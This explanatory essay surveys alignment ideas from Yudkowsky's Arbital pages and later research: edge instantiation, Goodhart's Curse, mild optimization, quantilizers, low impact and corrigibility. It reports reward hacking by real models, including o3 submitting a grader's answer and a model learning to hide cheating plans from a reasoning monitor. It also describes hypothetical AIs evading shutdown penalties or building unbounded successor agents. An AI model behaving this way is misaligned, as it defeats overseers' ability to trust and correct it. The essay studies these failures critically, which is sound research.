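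**Conservatism** is the proposal that an AI should learn a simple concept that covers as few things as possible beyond its examples. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" and "all primes between 3 and 19" both fit, but the second is more conservative because it includes only three other numbers, while the first includes infinitely many. Likewise, an AI that has seen twenty burritos should make one that closely resembles them, even if no one has shown it a poisoned burrito marked as a bad example. A conservative planner would also cook the burrito rather than assemble it with nanotechnology.

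Christiano suggested that the AI could make whatever was most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replied that this might still produce something strange. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and make something unlike any burrito it had seen.

**A safe impact measure** would let an AI avoid large effects in general, in the hope that "big" is easier to define than "bad".

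**Identifying ambiguous inductions** means noticing when several simple concepts fit the same examples. Yudkowsky imagines photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and photographs of empty forest, all taken on cloudy days. The simplest rule that separates them is image brightness. The AI should notice that "tanks" and "sunny days" also fit, and ask which one the user meant instead of settling on brightness.

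An AI with **mild optimization** would paint one car pink reasonably well and then stop, without building another AI to work harder.

"Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" is about what an AI takes its feedback to refer to. In its example, one person holds strawberries and other objects up to a webcam, and a second person presses a button when the object is a strawberry. The training data fits both "strawberry" and "whatever makes the second person press the button". An AI that learned the button concept might study that person's psychology and find another way to get the button pressed. Yudkowsky suggested tying the goal to the objects in front of the camera through a direct causal relation that does not pass through the person.

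Christiano gave a real example in the comments. The roboticist Chelsea Finn had told him about a robot that learned from demonstrations to put a block into a slot. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as though it was inside. Christiano thought that the researchers had fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. He noted that the case did not show the full difficulty. The robot had only found a flaw in its measurements, and its makers could see where the block was.

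Arbital's unfinished list of further problems is much sketchier:

- Task identification is the problem of telling the AI what its next task is and which outcomes would fulfil it. It belongs to a larger problem, which Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes. There the AI must also find an acceptable plan without bad side effects, and the user must be able to verify the plan by asking questions.
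- The AI's planning ability has to be connected to the task once the AI has identified it.
- Training protocols concern which concepts people could teach with labelled data, queries and conservatism, and which pivotal acts those concepts would make possible.
- Safe imitation would let an act-based agent copy what a person would do.
- Plan transparency would let people understand what the AI intends to do.
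- Epistemic-only hypotheticals are questions that should produce only an answer. Someone who asks how an AI might paint cars pink does not want it to start planning how to persuade the programmers to paint things pink.

Christiano objected to the whole approach. He wanted to turn nearly all these problems into ordinary learning problems and then find out which ones were hard. For example, if a person rejected plans with huge side effects, the AI could learn to avoid such plans. He pointed out that hand-coded solutions had a poor record compared with learned ones, and that later researchers would have better learning algorithms. Yudkowsky was willing to try both approaches in parallel, but he worried that experiments might not settle the disagreement before it mattered. A toy system could appear to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems resembled its training problems, and its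 success would be little evidence of how an AI would behave in much less familiar situations.

At MIRI, Taylor et al. (2016) explored eight research areas based on two approaches: specifying goals more accurately, and designing systems that avoid large side effects even when the goal is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's list includes problems of both kinds. The strawberry and tank problems concern what the AI takes its goal to be, while impact measures and mild optimization would limit the damage from a slightly wrong goal.

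AI agents now raise the same problem in ordinary office work, such as when a coding agent told to make software pass its tests edits the tests instead. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, warns that agents increasingly fail in this way and proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far their actions drift from what a person meant.

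## Edge instantiation, or why the best-scoring plan is often an extreme one

The broomstick that floods the workshop is an example of what Yudkowsky called edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in March 2016, claims that for most utility functions people might write down or teach an AI, the maximum lies at a "weird extreme" of the solution space. The designers choose a score that gives a high value to the ordinary outcome they have in mind. But some other outcome scores even higher, and it may be a very odd example of what they wanted or not what they wanted at all.

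His first illustration is the smile machine, from an old exchange with Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed training AIs on pictures of smiling faces so that they would make people smile. The molecular faces in Yudkowsky's reply are tiny because an AI with a mass M of material can make M/m faces of mass m, so it gets the most faces by making m as small as possible. Seventy tonnes of material is enough for a thousand adults with one smile each, or for seventy billion faces weighing a milligram each.

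Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of a resource between its own project, x, and everyone else, y. If its score is √x, each extra unit adds less to the score than the last, but the maximum is still x = 100 and y = 0. If its score is √x + √y, the maximum is an even split. So the best-scoring plan isn't always extreme, but it tends to be when the score omits something the agent can use up.

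Ambiguous instructions do more harm when an AI looks for the highest-scoring way to follow them. The ordinary smiles its makers had in mind rarely score highest, so the AI will surprise them systematically, whereas one that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would surprise them only sometimes.

### The cauldron, one patch at a time

Yudkowsky worked through a series of fixes to the cauldron example. In the most naive version, the broomstick's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The owner then forbids the broomstick to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. It stays within the limit by building small machines, which build more machines, and these flood the workshop.

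Next the owner tries the all-or-nothing score from the previous section, which fails because another bucket always makes success a little more certain.

The last repair is the threshold rule, under which the broomstick may flood the workshop but has no reason to. A real system, though, would have many parts, and a single part that ranks plans by some other measure is enough to bring the flood back. Yudkowsky's example is a component that suggests plans and tries to use as little disk space as possible. The easiest way to meet the threshold might also be to build a second agent that maximizes, since the rule doesn't apply to agents the broomstick builds.

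This is why he called the problem patch-resistant. In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, the term means that most simple fixes will make a difficulty reappear somewhere else. It does not mean that the difficulty is unsolvable. The page gives two main reasons why fixes fail:

- The bad behaviour may serve almost any goal. An AI that loses points for deleting its shutdown function can write another function that restarts it afterwards. If it also loses points for running after a shutdown, it can build a separate machine to carry on the work.
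- What people want may be too complicated for a simple rule to capture. If the makers of the smile machine forbid it to pin people's lips into a smile and have it aim at pleasant brain states, it proposes heroin. If they forbid drugs, it proposes a genetic change that makes the brain produce its own opiates.

The same page gives a precedent from the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm is good evidence of a burglar, but much weaker evidence if there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Causal models, which represent how burglars and earthquakes can each set off the alarm, made the special cases unnecessary. Yudkowsky doubted that human values had a comparably simple structure, so he hoped to find a set of safety properties that did.

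The precedent is less discouraging than it was in 2016, because large language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text, without programmers adding cases by hand. That helps a system work out what people mean, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it could understand them perfectly well and still pursue something else.

*Edge instantiation* lists three possible solutions. The AI's goals could cover everything people care about, as adding √y did above. The AI could search less hard, an idea called mild optimization. Or it could avoid large effects, though Yudkowsky noted that this would not catch every case, because some strange solutions have small effects. None of these was available, and he concluded that small increases in safety awareness would barely improve the outcome. That is a much stronger claim than the examples support. He seems to have meant it for debate,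 because the page still has his note to insert a bar for readers' probabilities under this claim and two others.

### The closest plan that nobody has forbidden

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains what tends to happen after each repair. If an AI ranks X highest and its programmers penalize X, the next-best plan is often the one most like X that escapes the penalty. The page's story follows an AI with the goal of making people happy, which at first tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish:

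1. The AI becomes more capable and plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that.
2. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule.
3. It starts looking for a new drug that is not on the schedule. They penalize giving people psychoactive drugs by force.
4. It plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for it. The programmers block each plan in turn.
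5. It goes back to the landladies, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit. It then finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

In each round the programmers add a penalty Pᵢ to the utility function Uᵢ, and the new function Uᵢ₊₁ gives acceptable results until the AI can find more options. The danger lies in the periods of acceptable results, when the programmers have reason to believe that the latest penalty worked.

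The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking one plan leaves the criterion in place. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans. The programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because an AI that avoids the centre square has no nearly identical square to play instead. Chess has far too many possible plans to list, but it fails the third condition because its rules define a win exactly. Human situations often meet all three conditions. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, for example, businesses frequently move to one that barely complies with the law.

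A commenter, evidently Paul Christiano, agreed with the reasoning but doubted that people would build the kind of system it described. He wrote that a system that maximizes X minus some improvised penalty "looks totally doomed", so sensible researchers would be trying other designs. Yudkowsky had once made a similar point more rudely, in a passage he later deleted, according to LessWrong's copy of the revisions. He wrote that programmers clever enough to keep such an AI under control would hardly be stupid enough to tell it to maximize happiness.

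Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might be about whether advanced AIs will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and he bet that Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose actions a person would approve of, would too once somebody worked out the design in detail. He promised to state on the page that the argument depends on this kind of maximizing. The argument applies to real systems only to the extent that they maximize in this way.

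### Goodhart's Curse and the optimizer's curse

An AI can also go wrong with a score that is right on average. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines two older ideas under a name that Yudkowsky coined. One is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs, useful or not.

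The optimizer's curse is that the option that looks best tends to be worse than it looks, even if no individual estimate is biased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University. Similarly, if every bidder in an auction makes an unbiased guess at an item's value, the winner probably guessed too high.

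Suppose 1,000 options have true values V drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and follows the same distribution, so an error of +2 is as likely as an error of −2.

The variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The largest estimate therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. To find the true value behind it, we need the share of the variation that comes from V:

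E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

The true value averages about 2.3, and the other half of the estimate is luck. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through the same case with trials of an intervention, where the true quality averages 2 when the measured performance is 4.

| Options | Best estimate | Its true value | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
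| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The disappointment grows from 1.1 with ten options to 3.4 with a million, because a longer list is more likely to include an option with a large lucky error. But the option chosen also gets better as the list grows.

Larger errors do more harm. If their standard deviation is 3, the highest of 1,000 estimates averages about 10, but the true value of that option averages only about 1. Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually modest but occasionally enormous, do even more harm. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the largest of 1,000 errors exceeds 450 about half the time. No true value is likely to be much above 3, so the error almost entirely determines which option wins. The winner's true value then averages close to zero, about the same as that of an option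 picked at random.

Picking the option with the highest estimated value also favors options whose estimates are unreliable. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten.

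Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls harder on unreliable estimates. In the first example this halves every estimate, which removes the average disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the dollar example it can change which option is chosen. Yudkowsky objected that the remedy assumes the prior expectations and the estimated error sizes are correct, and that a wide enough search would pick out the options for which they were wrong.

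For an AI, V is what people value and U is the utility function it has learned. An AI that maximizes U will tend to find options where U is too high. It can do this without knowing V or opposing it. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it can find smaller mistakes in U.

Yudkowsky argued that having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate, and be careful where it is unsure, would not be enough, because the AI would still need a formal target T to estimate, and T could itself be wrong. Suppose its makers define T by what human brains want. Early on, the AI knows little about brains, so it takes a shout of "stop!" as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that T is highest when everyone has heroin. People can go on shouting, but the AI no longer learns anything about T from it, so its caution no longer protects them.

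### When the maximum is harmless

Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three have the same true value, the average disappointment is 0.85. When their true values are 3 apart, it falls to 0.07, and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper understated the curse because of a mistake in the simulation. It gave a disappointment of 0.22 at a separation of 1, and the correct figure is 0.54.

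The case where U and V are normally distributed is also fairly benign. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, pointed out that if the two are positively correlated and people can see only U, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. Yudkowsky included this on the Arbital page and conceded that nobody had yet stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse "in a convincing way".

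Thomas and Kwa (2023) took up that sentence in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. They modelled optimization as keeping only the options for which V + X exceeds a threshold, then raised the threshold. If the tail of X falls off faster than an exponential, as a normal distribution's does, the average V keeps rising. If X has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average V may rise at first but then falls back to what a random choice would give, even though the scores are enormous.

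The reason is that extreme values are much rarer in a normal distribution than in a heavy-tailed one. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five, so a very high total most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. With heavy tails, one huge value is more likely than two large ones, so nearly all of the total comes from one source, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

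The result depends on V and X being independent, which Thomas and Kwa call a really strong assumption. A later review of the post uses smiles to illustrate the problem with this assumption. Smiles reliably indicate happiness in an ordinary world but stop indicating it in a world with more imitation faces than people. The error appears in the kind of world that the optimizer is searching for, so it is not random noise.

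That is also why the theorem does not quite cover edge instantiation. The molecular faces are bad because they use up material that people need, and the optimizer could do worse than a random choice. In a comment on the post, its authors say that earlier papers by Zhuang and by Skalse, each with colleagues, had already formalized that kind of case. Skalse's group showed that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the reward while giving people less of what they want. The agent with the score √x is a simple example.

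### Trained systems

Present-day language models do not list every possible plan and pick the best, but these arguments may still apply to them because training is itself a search. It repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its reward. Yudkowsky argued on the Arbital page that this favours behaviour whose reward is mistakenly high, just as choosing from a list does. But training also favours some solutions for reasons unrelated to reward, and it starts from a model that already behaves in fairly ordinary ways.

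Developers often use that starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trains against a reward that another model has learned from people's judgements. A penalty keeps the new model's outputs close to the original's, based on a measure of the difference between them called KL divergence. In experiments published by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2022, the true quality of the outputs rose and then started to fall as the KL divergence grew, while the learned reward kept rising.

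Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty is not always enough. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/R² probability of an error larger than R. A model could behave normally except for one output in a million, which has an error of at least a trillion. Its average reward would rise by at least a million, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.00004. Nearly all its outputs would be unchanged, and so no more useful. If errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty outweighs the reward gained this way and works as intended. The actual reward models tested in the paper had tails consistent with light-tailed errors.

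A reader of the Arbital page suggested adversarial examples as another link to trained systems. Someone can alter the pixels of a picture so that an image classifier becomes very confident the picture shows a cat. This is possible because a picture has so many pixels to adjust. An optimizer would have a similar number of ways to raise the score on a learned measure of human happiness.

The clearest recent evidence concerns reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI models, found OpenAI's o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR suggested that the difference might be because o3 could see the full scoring code on RE-Bench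 but usually not on the other tasks. In one case, o3 found the grader's precomputed answer and submitted it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version built from real software bugs. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero.

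Both studies support the claim that a capable system will often raise its score directly when it can, which is weaker than edge instantiation. The models took readily available shortcuts, and neither study shows that they compared a wide range of plans or found the one with the highest possible score. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* also had no ordinary solution for an extreme one to beat.

An OpenAI experiment more closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, while a second model read its written reasoning. At first the model often stated its plan to cheat, which made the cheating easy to catch. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed such a plan. With enough training, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning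 and kept cheating.

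## Mild optimization, or doing a job without doing it as hard as possible

Suppose someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. A sensible painter would stop once the car looked pink. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky described an AI that would stop there too, because it would have no drive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score for painting cars. He also listed thirteen other names for the idea, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

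A goal with a ceiling is not enough, because the AI can always make success a little more certain, as the broomstick did with its extra buckets. It might add a second coat, a spare camera and a fence to keep other painters away, then paint more cars in case the first was only a convincing model of a car.

Yudkowsky argued more generally that an AI has a reason to use all the energy it can reach if every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule).

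### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some standard, without looking for the best one. Bostrom suggested building AI systems that satisfice, and the broomstick's 95% threshold is an example.

Such a rule permits a flood as well as three buckets, so the outcome depends heavily on which acceptable plan the AI finds first. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the goal. Bostrom himself acknowledged this flaw.

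The objection is older than Arbital. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) described a satisficer whose goal was to be 90% sure of having built ten paperclips. He worried that if the system could rewrite itself, it might become a maximizer, since that is one way to reach the required level.

Yudkowsky argued that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer that examines its own way of choosing finds it acceptable, but it also finds maximizing acceptable, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. The change could also be much smaller than a complete rewrite, since at many points in a program taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Even installing a thermostat adds a device that pushes part of the world towards a target.

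He allowed one exception, which was that optimization might stay mild if the AI used only fixed, known algorithms that never maximize and built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. But an AI under those limits could do few of the jobs people want an AGI for.

Satisficing may also do little to stop an AI from acquiring resources. One reason is that an agent with more resources usually has more ways to meet its standard. If most of the acceptable plans begin with acquiring resources, an agent that picks any acceptable plan will usually acquire them. Alexander Turner published a post on this subject in 2021, titled "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power".

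### Limits on effort

Another approach is to restrict how hard the AI can work. A good chess program would beat nearly every customer, so game designers limit how many moves ahead it searches. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they stop training a model before it fits the quirks of its training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that most AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they were not capable of anything else. This kind of mildness disappears as systems improve.

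Deliberately limiting how hard a system optimizes requires a way to measure optimization, and nobody had a good one. Several measures of something like intelligence existed, but the paper reported no known attempt to penalize a system for optimizing too much. It suggested looking for a penalty that would lead a system to finish quickly and waste little, because a cruder one might only make the system worse at its job.

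Yudkowsky's main concern was that an AI could stay within its limit by getting something else to do the work. A person who is clever and lazy enough may eventually build an AGI because that takes less effort than doing the job. Suppose the car-painting AI has a budget of one hour's computation and can write a second AI in ten minutes. The second AI has no budget, so the first AI's limit doesn't restrict how much computation goes into painting the car.

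His proposed answer was to count all the optimization that the AI sets going. An AI limited to a level θ could build another AI only if that one also stayed within θ. The count would have to include "daemons", optimizing processes that arise unintentionally inside a system or its surroundings. He offered no way to calculate θ. He thought that machine learning at the time could hardly show either problem, so he expected most progress to come from unbounded analysis. This view is somewhat dated, since coding agents now routinely start other agents, and an experimenter could at least count them.

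### Taylor's quantilizer

The most developed proposal came from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, she proposed an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. She called it a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Its designers choose a base distribution D, which gives a probability to every available action. For example, D could be how likely a person would be to take each action.
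2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, it keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up 1% of the probability in D.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in D.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that D allows.

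The safety argument takes two lines. The agent discards everything outside the top fraction, so it has to scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No action a can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and that the utility function leaves out. As long as c is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

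E[c | Q] ≤ E[c | D]/q

Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution is catastrophic, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1%. If catastrophic plans are as common among high-scoring plans as elsewhere, the chance stays at one in a million. A maximizer, by contrast, would pick a catastrophic plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

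The bound does not depend on what the catastrophe is or how badly the designers wrote the utility function. Quantilizing also permits original plans, as long as D gives them some probability. Taylor showed that quantilizing gets the highest expected utility of any strategy that meets the same bound.

Yudkowsky explained the rule by imagining an adversary who can make some outcomes very bad, as long as the average harm under D is at most k. The adversary can concentrate all the harm on a single action with a probability of one in a million, making that action's harm a million times k. An agent that always takes that action causes the full harm, while a quantilizer spreads its choices over many actions and so causes at most k/q on average.

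This limit is stricter than the KL penalty from the previous section, which restricts an average difference between two distributions. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, the original model would make the enormous error only once in 10²⁴ outputs, so the new model made it 10¹⁸ times more likely with almost no increase in KL divergence. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could make the error at most 100 times more likely.

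### What the bound leaves open

Everything depends on the base distribution. It has to be safe to sample from, and it also has to contain enough good plans, because the bound applies to success too. If D solves a problem one time in 10,000, a quantilizer solves it at most 1/q times as often:

| q | Most that a one-in-a-million catastrophe can rise to | Most that a one-in-10,000 success can rise to |
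|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | certain |

In this example, a quantilizer can be sure of solving the problem only if its designers accept up to a 1% risk of catastrophe. The method works best for jobs that people already do fairly well, where doing somewhat better is enough. Yudkowsky similarly objected that if a very good long-term future is improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of it.

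MIRI suggested that a quantilizer might avoid the satisficer's tendency to hand its work to a maximizer, because handing over decisions could be a bizarre, and therefore improbable, action under D. Yudkowsky thought this was the most important part of the idea. The assumption that delegation is bizarre was safer in 2015 than it is now, because it fails if D represents what people do and people regularly give difficult jobs to AI agents.

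Repeated use is a more serious problem. If each decision has a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 1% under the base distribution.

The risk grows when decisions build on each other. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and a person would take each step one time in 100, and so all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could take each step every time, if that step made up the top 1% of its options. It would then be certain to cause the catastrophe while staying within its limit at each step. In general, the bound after n steps is (1/q)ⁿ times the original risk.

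The designers could restore the original bound by applying the rule once to a whole plan. But the agent then narrows its options to the best 1% only once, however long the plan is, which is about as much selection as seven yes-or-no questions provide.

A quantilizer's guarantee also requires that the harm be the only thing missing from the utility function. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee disappears when actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden harms. Suppose that one rare action in D secretly does enormous good and another does equally enormous harm. The two cancel out, so the base distribution looks fine on average and pure imitation still has a guarantee, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful action and discard the good one. If hidden harms are limited but benefits are not,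 the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximization, depending on the numbers.

Carey's analysis also suggests how to choose q when hidden benefits are not an issue. If the average hidden harm under D is k, the guaranteed performance is the quantilizer's expected utility minus k/q. With k at 0.1, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the possible loss from 1 point to 10, so the reduction improves the guarantee only if it raises expected utility by more than 9 points. In practice, designers would have to estimate k, even though it measures harms they forgot to write down.

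### Low impact

Mild optimization restricts how hard an AI tries, unlike low impact, which restricts how much the AI changes the world. A low-impact AI asked to paint a car pink would avoid paint made of self-replicating machines, because these would go on changing the world after the car was painted.

Arbital's *Low impact* contains one proposed measure. It compares the outcome of a policy π with the outcome of a policy π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

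Impact(π) = E[distance between (o | π₀) and (o | π)]

Here o is the outcome, and the distance might be how far all the atoms in the world have moved. The AI would subtract some multiple of this distance from its score. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed a related version, which describes the world by a few key features and compares their probabilities with and without the AI's action.

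These measures count good effects as well as bad ones. Suppose an AI has to build a house for someone with as little impact as possible. Taylor and colleagues note that living in the house would change the owner's career and the local economy, so the AI might get a better score by building it and keeping the owner out. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same.

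One repair is to exempt whatever follows from the completed task, and the paper suggests that a causal model of the world might help to separate these effects from the others. But if the AI paints a car with self-replicating pink machines, their later spread also follows from the completed task. The AI would have to distinguish harmless consequences, such as people noticing the car, from harmful ones. That brings back the question of what people value, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

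Yudkowsky listed several other ways for the measure to fail:

- **Weather.** Small disturbances grow until they alter the weather everywhere. If lifting a paintbrush eventually moves every molecule in the atmosphere, causing a hurricane on purpose may add nothing to the penalty.
- **Stasis.** An AI that wants the world to match the do-nothing outcome might take control of a great deal of it to prevent differences.
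- **A backup AI.** Armstrong noticed that if a second AI would take over the job whenever the first did nothing, then each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference. Together they could have an enormous impact.

The penalty can also be too strong. Someone once wrote a proposed penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. Yudkowsky says he responded by waving his hands and making an "Aaaaaaaaaaa" sound. An AI with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing already tiny probabilities of a vast penalty.

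He did see a more modest use for an imperfect measure. It could list a plan's effects in order of size, so that people could review the large ones before the AI went ahead. People would judge those effects, so the measure would only have to list all the large ones.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be both mild and low-impact. An AI that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will search for flaws in how impact is measured. A mild AI with no regard for impact might hit on an easy plan that happens to fill the galaxies with pink cars. He thought an AI with both properties and a small, clear goal might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

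### From the 2016 paper to tests

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", MIRI's 2016 paper, included impact measures and mild optimization among its eight research areas and called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study". In *New paper* (2016), MIRI related the eight areas to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had come out a month earlier and also covered side effects.

They proposed testing mild optimization by building video games with glitches that a very clever player could exploit, then looking for ways to design agents that score well without using them. *ImpossibleBench*, described in the previous section, resembles the first half of this proposal, but it does not compare mild agents with maximizers.

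Carey came closer. He used three simulated environments in which the score given to the agent differed from what its designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley to a finish line, but its score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the agent should get a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points.

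The base distributions came from recordings of people playing. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the recordings with the highest scores, and compared them with agents that imitated all the recordings and agents that maximized the score.

The maximizers exploited the flawed score in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q at 0.01, which meant learning from about 38 of 3,835 recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. Carey overstates the result in the abstract by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

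The pattern did not match the theory either. Of the three environments, only pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because the missing part of its score could only be a penalty. One likely reason is that the trained agents only approximated a quantilizer, because each had a limited number of recordings and learned to imitate them imperfectly.

Researchers have also tested impact measures on trained agents. Turner proposed penalizing an agent for changing how well it could achieve unrelated goals. For instance, a robot that smashes a vase can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase. His index of posts on *impact regularization* includes empirical results from February 2020 and "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" from that December. The December work used puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Agents with the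 penalty completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. This is encouraging, but the agents in these puzzles had no people to deceive and no way to build a second agent.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models have made it easier to approximate, because a model trained on human writing provides a distribution over things a person might write. A developer can draw n answers from the model and use the one with the highest score, a common method called best-of-n sampling. The chosen answer is one of the n draws, so its hidden harm cannot exceed the total for all n. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of an ordinary answer, which is Taylor's bound with q = 1/n.

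The bound does not ensure a better answer. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true quality of answers chosen by best-of-n sampling could fall once n became large enough. The model's ordinary answers also have to be safe, and an agent that uses the method at every step faces the same compounding risk as Taylor's quantilizer.

Recent work has looked at whether language models are mild without any special design. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* page lists a March 2025 report on BioBlue, a set of benchmarks with simplified tasks based on ideas from biology and economics. The report's title describes "systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes". If this holds up, training on human text does not by itself give a model a human sense of when to stop. But the tasks are much simpler than real work, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

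In a December 2025 research agenda, Roland Pihlakas proposed a remedy based on homeostasis and diminishing returns. Homeostasis is how a body keeps quantities such as temperature near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. An AI with many such targets would have a reason to stop painting, because more work on the car would take resources from its other goals. This has the same effect as adding √y to the score in the previous section, and the same weakness, which is that the AI will still sacrifice anything its designers left off the list.

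## Corrigibility, or an AI that accepts correction

Designers will probably leave something out of any goals they give an AI. If they notice in time, they will want to stop the AI and change its goals. A corrigible AI lets them do this, even when its current goals give it a reason to prevent the change. A task AGI also needs this property, because the people who give it orders will sometimes want to cancel them.

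### The 2015 paper and Arbital's pages

Both the term and the formal problem come from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), not from Arbital. The paper was for a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, the month Arbital began. It defined the term and showed why even a very simple version of the problem is hard. Yudkowsky was a co-author, as was Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. *Forum digest* (2015), a March summary of research posts on AI control, already lists *Corrigibility* as the paper that introduced the problem.

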